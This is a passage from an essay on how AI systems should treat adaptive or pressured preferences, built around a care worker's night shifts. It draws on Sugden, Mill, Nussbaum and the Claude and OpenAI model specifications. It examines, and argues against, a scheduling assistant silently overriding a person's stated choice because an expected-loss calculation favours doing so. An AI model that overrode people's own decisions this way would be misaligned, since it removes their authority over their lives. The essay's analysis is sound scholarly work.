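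The dollar amounts are much less certain than the pattern. The experimenters told students that a mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of those at their university took part. No university reached that threshold, so no mass deactivation took place. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of reaching it at about 45%, which means many of them took the choice seriously. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more.

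Users also disagreed more than the averages show. Some 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, compared with 46% of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept this. When the researchers asked about living in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred it. The first question concerned a month without the app on campus and the second its disappearance everywhere, so a learner should not treat answers to one as answers to the other.

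A student who demanded $55 to leave TikTok may have been completely sincere and need not have adapted to anything. Such students want to stay, given what everyone else is doing, but they reject the situation that makes them want to. A value-learning system that took their use of the platform, or their refusal to quit, as endorsement would be wrong about 60% of these TikTok users.

The care worker could be in the same position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that permanent nights are worth −2 to her while her colleagues also work them. Refusing alone is worth −5, because the others would have to cover for her and might resent it. A rota in which all staff take turns is worth 0. She would say, even in private, that she prefers staying on nights to refusing alone, yet she would be better off if everyone took turns. A trial in which she alone moved to day shifts could miss this, because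 she might spend three months feeling guilty about her colleagues and return to nights with relief.

### What a scheduling assistant could run now

The four methods differ in cost and in how well they deal with habituation and pressure.

| Method | Cost and delay | Against habituation | Against pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the consequences | Low for a follow-up question, though it has to wait for the results; a simulation avoids the wait but needs a reliable forecast | Weak if she has adapted by the time she answers | Weak, since her employer may still read the rating |
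| Asking for ideals | Very low, with no delay | Reveals wishes she has given up on, but not wishes that have faded | Weak, though "ideally" may sound less like a complaint |
| Removal | High, because someone has to cover her nights for weeks or months | The best of the four, provided that it also tests changes in the other direction | Partial, since asking for a trial may itself look disloyal |
| Changing what everyone does | Low as a question, very high as a trial | Weak as a question, stronger as a trial | Good against pressure from colleagues, but needs a secret ballot against the employer |

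The assistant could already add a delayed rating and a question about ideals. It has a record of which rota each person worked, so a month later it could ask how the nights had affected their sleep and their family, and whether they would choose the same rota again. A general-purpose chatbot with a memory could also ask how its advice had turned out. That would catch some of the regret that Sharma and colleagues missed in Claude conversations. But the people the advice harmed most may have stopped using the service, so the replies would probably make the advice look better than it was.

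It could also ask all staff at once whether they would rather keep permanent nights or share them out. The ballot should be secret and counted by someone other than the employer. A vote would separate "I don't want to be the one who refuses" from "I want us to work this way", though it would not give anyone experience of the shared rota.

Removing the condition is harder, because an assistant can suggest a trial of day shifts but only the employer can pay for the cover. If there is money for only a few trials, the assistant should keep some places for night workers who say they are content, chosen at random. Offering every place to night workers who say they would ideally work days would miss those who have fully adapted, because their ideals now match their hours.

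## When a system may act against what a person says

The scheduling assistant may have to publish next month's rota before anyone can arrange a secret ballot or a trial of day shifts. The care worker has said "I am content", and the assistant has good reasons to doubt her answer. That doubt alone does not entitle it to put her on day shifts.

### Doubting an answer and taking over a decision

A judge treats a witness's testimony as evidence about what happened and gives it only as much weight as it deserves. An election official has to count a valid ballot even if the voter was badly informed, because casting it is an exercise of *authority*, the standing to settle a matter. When the care worker agrees to stay on nights, her "yes" is evidence about what she endorses, and it may also be her decision about her own working life.

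Weak evidence leaves the assistant mostly uncertain about what a person endorses. In the earlier illustration, the worker's "yes" under pressure raised the probability that she endorses working nights only from 0.5 to 0.53. That barely supports keeping her on nights, and it does not support moving her to days. Strong evidence would not be enough either. Even if her sister were certain, and right, that she would be happier on days, the sister would have no right to phone the employer and change her hours. The assistant can also accept her decision to stay on nights without recording that she likes them.

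Her authority does not cover her clients' safety. If the assistant takes her off night shifts to protect a client, it does not have to claim to know what she really wants.

Pressure can invalidate a decision as well as weaken it as evidence of what the person wants. Courts, for example, may set aside a contract that someone signed under threat. Habituation usually doesn't invalidate a decision, and courts don't set aside a contract because the signer had got used to its terms. Even when pressure invalidates a decision, the person who was pressured keeps the authority to make it. If a gang has threatened voters, the remedy is to hold a new vote with better protection, and election officials may not fill in the ballots by guessing how people would have voted.

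A calculation of expected losses can hide this. Suppose that moving her to days when she endorses nights is a loss of 10, and so is leaving her on nights when she doesn't. If the probability that she endorses nights is 0.53, moving her has an expected loss of 5.3 and leaving her has one of 4.7. If wrongly leaving her were a loss of 12, the expected loss of leaving her would rise to 5.6, and a system that only minimised expected losses would move her without saying anything to her, because nothing in the calculation represents her standing to decide.

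Even so, asking her in private reduces the expected loss. If both losses are again 10 and her private answer is as informative as a free one in the earlier illustration, following it has an expected loss of about 1.9. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless it adds a loss of more than about 2.8. If she has grown used to nights, though, the assistant will gain almost nothing by asking.

### Leaving the decision with her

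The economist Robert Sugden has long argued against correcting people's preferences. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who treat a person as a rational inner self inside a faulty psychological shell and try to give the inner self what it wants. Their example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Joe may have no hidden true preference for a planner to recover, because someone with his tastes and flawless reasoning might also find the cake more attractive at the front, and would make no mistake in doing so.

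The care worker may be in Joe's position. If she would come to prefer whichever rota she worked, there may be no further fact about which one she really prefers. In that case, an assistant that overrode her answer would be replacing one preference shaped by her circumstances with another.

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. People can value this freedom while knowing that their tastes will change and that some of their choices will be mistakes.

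Designers' judgements are also shaped by circumstance, even if designers are as confident about what staff want as the men Mill criticised were about what women wanted. The company that makes the assistant sells it to the employer, who has an interest in which of the staff's answers it discounts. A system that is allowed to discount what staff say can also dismiss their complaints. It might predict that a new recruit who hates night shifts will get used to them, as others have, and ignore her request for day shifts.

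Deferring to what the care worker says works well if she has grown used to nights but could move to days at the same pay by ticking a box. She might like her life better on days, but she might also have liked it better in any job she never applied for, and she can still switch.

A worker's stated preference for night work is a poor guide if she gives it because her employer may read the answer. An assistant that acts on it is in effect deferring to the employer. Sugden's criterion does not require this, because a worker who cannot safely ask for days has less opportunity than one who can. Under this criterion, one can object to her options without judging her preferences. It is less clear how good her options must be. If night work is better for her than unemployment, she and her employer both gain from the bargain, and anyone who thinks it unfair needs a standard other than mutual gain.

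### Correcting her preference or guaranteeing a minimum

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill imagines a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, a bystander may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because they do not want to fall into the river. The person's own aims justify the interference. Theories of informed preference, such as Railton's, extend this idea to a person's good in general.

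Mill adds that if the danger is only possible, the bystander should warn the person and let them decide whether to risk it. A scheduling assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. If the care worker wrongly believes that day staff earn less, it can tell her. But if she knows the facts and has grown used to nights, the assistant has no mistake to correct. To act against her stated preference, it would have to guess how she would feel if she had spent the past few years differently.

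Acting on a guess about what a worker really wants can backfire when she is under pressure to hide it. Suppose the assistant correctly infers that she wants day shifts but is afraid to say so, and moves her off nights. Her employer sees that she changed shifts soon after a survey and can work out why. The move gives her the shift she wants but exposes her to the penalty that made her hide her preference.

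Nussbaum's alternative is a list of ten central capabilities, so it does not require estimating what anyone would want. These are things that every person should be able to do or be, including having good health, forming attachments to other people and playing. She argues that governments should secure each capability up to a threshold for everyone, including people who are content with less. People may still choose not to use a capability. Someone with plenty of food may fast, and someone with enough leisure may choose to work all the time, which is very different from working all the time because nothing limits an employer's demands.

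*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies a similar idea to economies with very capable AI. An AI system can become very good at satisfying wants that "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", so the satisfaction of wants may be a poor measure of how well people are doing. Ruan would instead measure how much a system adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it. Gains elsewhere cannot make up for a fall below a critical threshold, so higher pay could not compensate for a rota that ruined the care worker's health. The theory is still conceptual, and applying it requires specifying who counts, which capabilities matter, over what period, and who may legitimately decide.

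Suppose the employer adopts two minimum standards: an offer of day work for everyone after a year of nights, and a fixed number of hours' rest between shifts. If the care worker has grown used to nights, she receives the offer however content she sounds, and she can turn it down. If she is afraid of her employer, she receives the offer without having to ask, but she may not dare to accept it. The rest period protects her better because it applies whatever she says, but for the same reason it removes a choice. A colleague who wants to work back-to-back nights for two months to clear a debt cannot, even if she fully endorses the plan.

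Someone also has to set the threshold. A low threshold protects few people, while a high one rules out lives that some people endorse. Khader warns that outsiders who set it may mistake a deliberate trade-off for deprivation.

### Rules that fit the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop using anyone's preferences, corrected or not, as the target for AI systems. Matching a person's preferences makes sense only if those preferences are complete, stay the same over time, and do not depend on context or other people. Once they change or conflict, it is unclear which ones a system should match. Learning a reward from people's judgements still suits narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Otherwise, a specialised system should meet the standards of its job, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

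Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake in a system negotiate these standards. They prefer negotiation to adding up people's preferences, which rewards people for misreporting what they want and treats a judgement about one norm as a judgement on everything. They expect negotiation to produce many systems with different norms, because AI has many uses and people's values differ.

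We expect a good human rota manager to share unpopular shifts fairly, let people rest, explain decisions, keep complaints confidential and make sure that clients have cover, rather than to satisfy each employee's preferences as fully as possible. An assistant with similar duties could do its job while knowing much less about what the care worker wants deep down. For example, a rule might move everybody on permanent nights to days for three months of every second year. If she has grown used to nights, this would let her compare them with days again. If she is afraid, she would not have to ask, and nobody could take her move to days as a complaint.

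But the people who agree to the rules may be afraid or used to their situation. Night staff who have all adapted might vote to keep permanent nights, and frightened staff might accept whatever the employer proposes. The standard could instead be what they *would* agree to under fair conditions, but then someone has to decide which conditions are fair and estimate what people would agree to under them. Idealised preferences raise the same difficulties.

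Agreeing on a rule still has practical advantages over asking each person individually. Staff can vote in secret, people who have left night shifts or not yet started them can take part, and nobody has to single themselves out. An outsider can also check more easily whether the assistant has followed a rule about rest than whether it has correctly inferred what someone wants.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, a public document that describes the behaviour the company wants. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. The survey falls short of the negotiation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, because respondents cannot reject a rule.

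### What the assistant can do short of overriding her

If the assistant doubts the care worker's "yes", it has options besides obeying or ignoring it. The responses below all leave the decision with her, but each has a drawback if she endorsed working nights all along.

| Response | What the assistant does | Cost if she endorsed nights all along |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again privately | Puts the question through a channel her employer cannot read | She has to repeat herself, and may feel that nobody believes her |
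| Inform | Tells her about pay, health risks and her right to refuse | She sits through facts she knew, or a lecture she didn't want |
| Show alternatives | Sets out the day rotas that are actually open to her | She may become less content without becoming better off |
| Preserve exit | Keeps a day place available to her for a year | A colleague cannot have the place, and the employer pays for spare cover |
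| Decline to deepen dependence | Does not suggest a nights-only contract, or offer to take over the shift swaps she still arranges herself | She loses some security or convenience |
| Leave the answer out of training data | Follows her answer for now, but does not use it to predict what she or others want | Her real view counts for nothing in later decisions |

Showing someone alternatives can do harm if those alternatives are unavailable. Someone who has come to accept night shifts gains nothing from hearing about day shifts that her employer will never offer, and Breakey would say she had good reason to stop wanting them. The assistant should therefore find out what is available before it raises her hopes.

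Declining to deepen dependence comes closest to overriding her. The assistant takes nothing away by not suggesting a nights-only contract, but if she asks for one and it refuses, it is acting against what she says and needs the same justification as it would for moving her to days. A check before she signs, with a shorter contract as an option, would usually be enough.

Leaving answers out of the data changes nobody's hours today, but it can silence the people it is meant to protect. For example, a company might have 50 night workers on visas, 40 of whom endorse nights, and 50 others, of whom only 10 do. Half of the staff endorse nights. If the company discards the visa holders' answers because they are under pressure, even a perfect survey of everyone else will put support at 20%, and the company might abolish a rota that half its staff want. Discarding only the visa holders' contented answers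 would be worse, since only their complaints would remain. It would be better to keep all the answers, give the visa holders' contented ones little weight, and collect private answers from some of them.

How much effort the assistant should make depends partly on how hard a mistake would be to undo. One more month of nights is easy to reverse, so a private question and a visible way out may be enough. If the care worker is about to sell her house to live closer to her night clients, the assistant has more reason to show her the alternatives, even if doing so might annoy her.

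### What two developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell et al.) lists five things for Claude to consider when it helps someone: what the person wants right now, their deeper goals, the unstated standards a good answer should meet, their autonomy and their well-being. On most everyday matters, Claude may voice concerns but should then defer to the person. For example, it should try to fix a bug the way the user wants even if it disagrees with the approach. It should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and it should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

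The constitution's guidance on reliance gives endorsement a larger role. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

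The passage does not define "endorse on reflection" or specify how much the person would have to know, or whether someone who already depends on Claude is in a position to judge. It also refers to the person's interest, which is a different standard. A user might sincerely approve of a reliance that was weakening their skills, which would meet the first standard but fail the second.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company describing this faithfulness as "understanding and helping people pursue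 what matters to them".

OpenAI's new Model Spec comes close to separating evidence of what a person wants from the authority to act on it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against models that only follow instructions literally or optimise for immediate approval. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because the model would be substituting its own judgement. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT may point out that they could regret it and help them think, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made.

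In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the Model Spec's August and October versions, reports that OpenAI counts both ordering the cake at once and flatly refusing as violations. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, GPT should then place the order if the user confirms, and should not ask at all if the request is for cupcakes for a child's class.

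This settles a conflict like the one between Alice's two instructions about fast food by letting the present self decide, after a reminder of what the earlier self wanted. Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. The reminder suits a craving that may pass in ten minutes. It would help the care worker less if she had once asked the assistant never to leave her on night shifts for more than a year. After two years, she might confirm the exception without hesitation because she had grown used to working nights.

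In another example, GPT learns of a user's peanut allergy from an old order confirmation, and the user then asks for chicken pad thai. GPT should ask whether the user wants an allergy note on the order, rather than adding one silently or ordering without mentioning the allergy. By the same reasoning, if the scheduling assistant inferred from old messages that the care worker was unhappy, it should raise the matter with her before changing her hours. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar case in which GPT compares job offers. GPT may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also wants GPT to keep what users have said separate from what it has inferred.

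The Spec's wording about reflection is as open to interpretation as Anthropic's. thezvi summarises part of the guidance as telling GPT to check when someone might not endorse their request on reflection. The quoted passage mentions regret and a person's "deeper commitments", but it does not explain when regret should count or what makes one commitment deeper than another. If the care worker once cared about family dinners and now cares about not letting her clients down, GPT would have to ask her which matters more, and the nights might have shaped her answer.

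Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe. The documents also give whoever deploys the model considerable control. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to follow a business's restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, as when an airline forbids its customer service assistant to discuss the weather. The care worker's employer might tell the assistant not to mention day shifts, and a shortage of night staff would be a plausible reason. Claude should give a business less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows, and users are entitled to some things whatever the business wants. Claude would have to judge whether either limit covers a tired worker who has not heard about the day rota. If it followed the instruction, it could still ask her whether she was content with nights, but it could not tell her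 about the day shifts.
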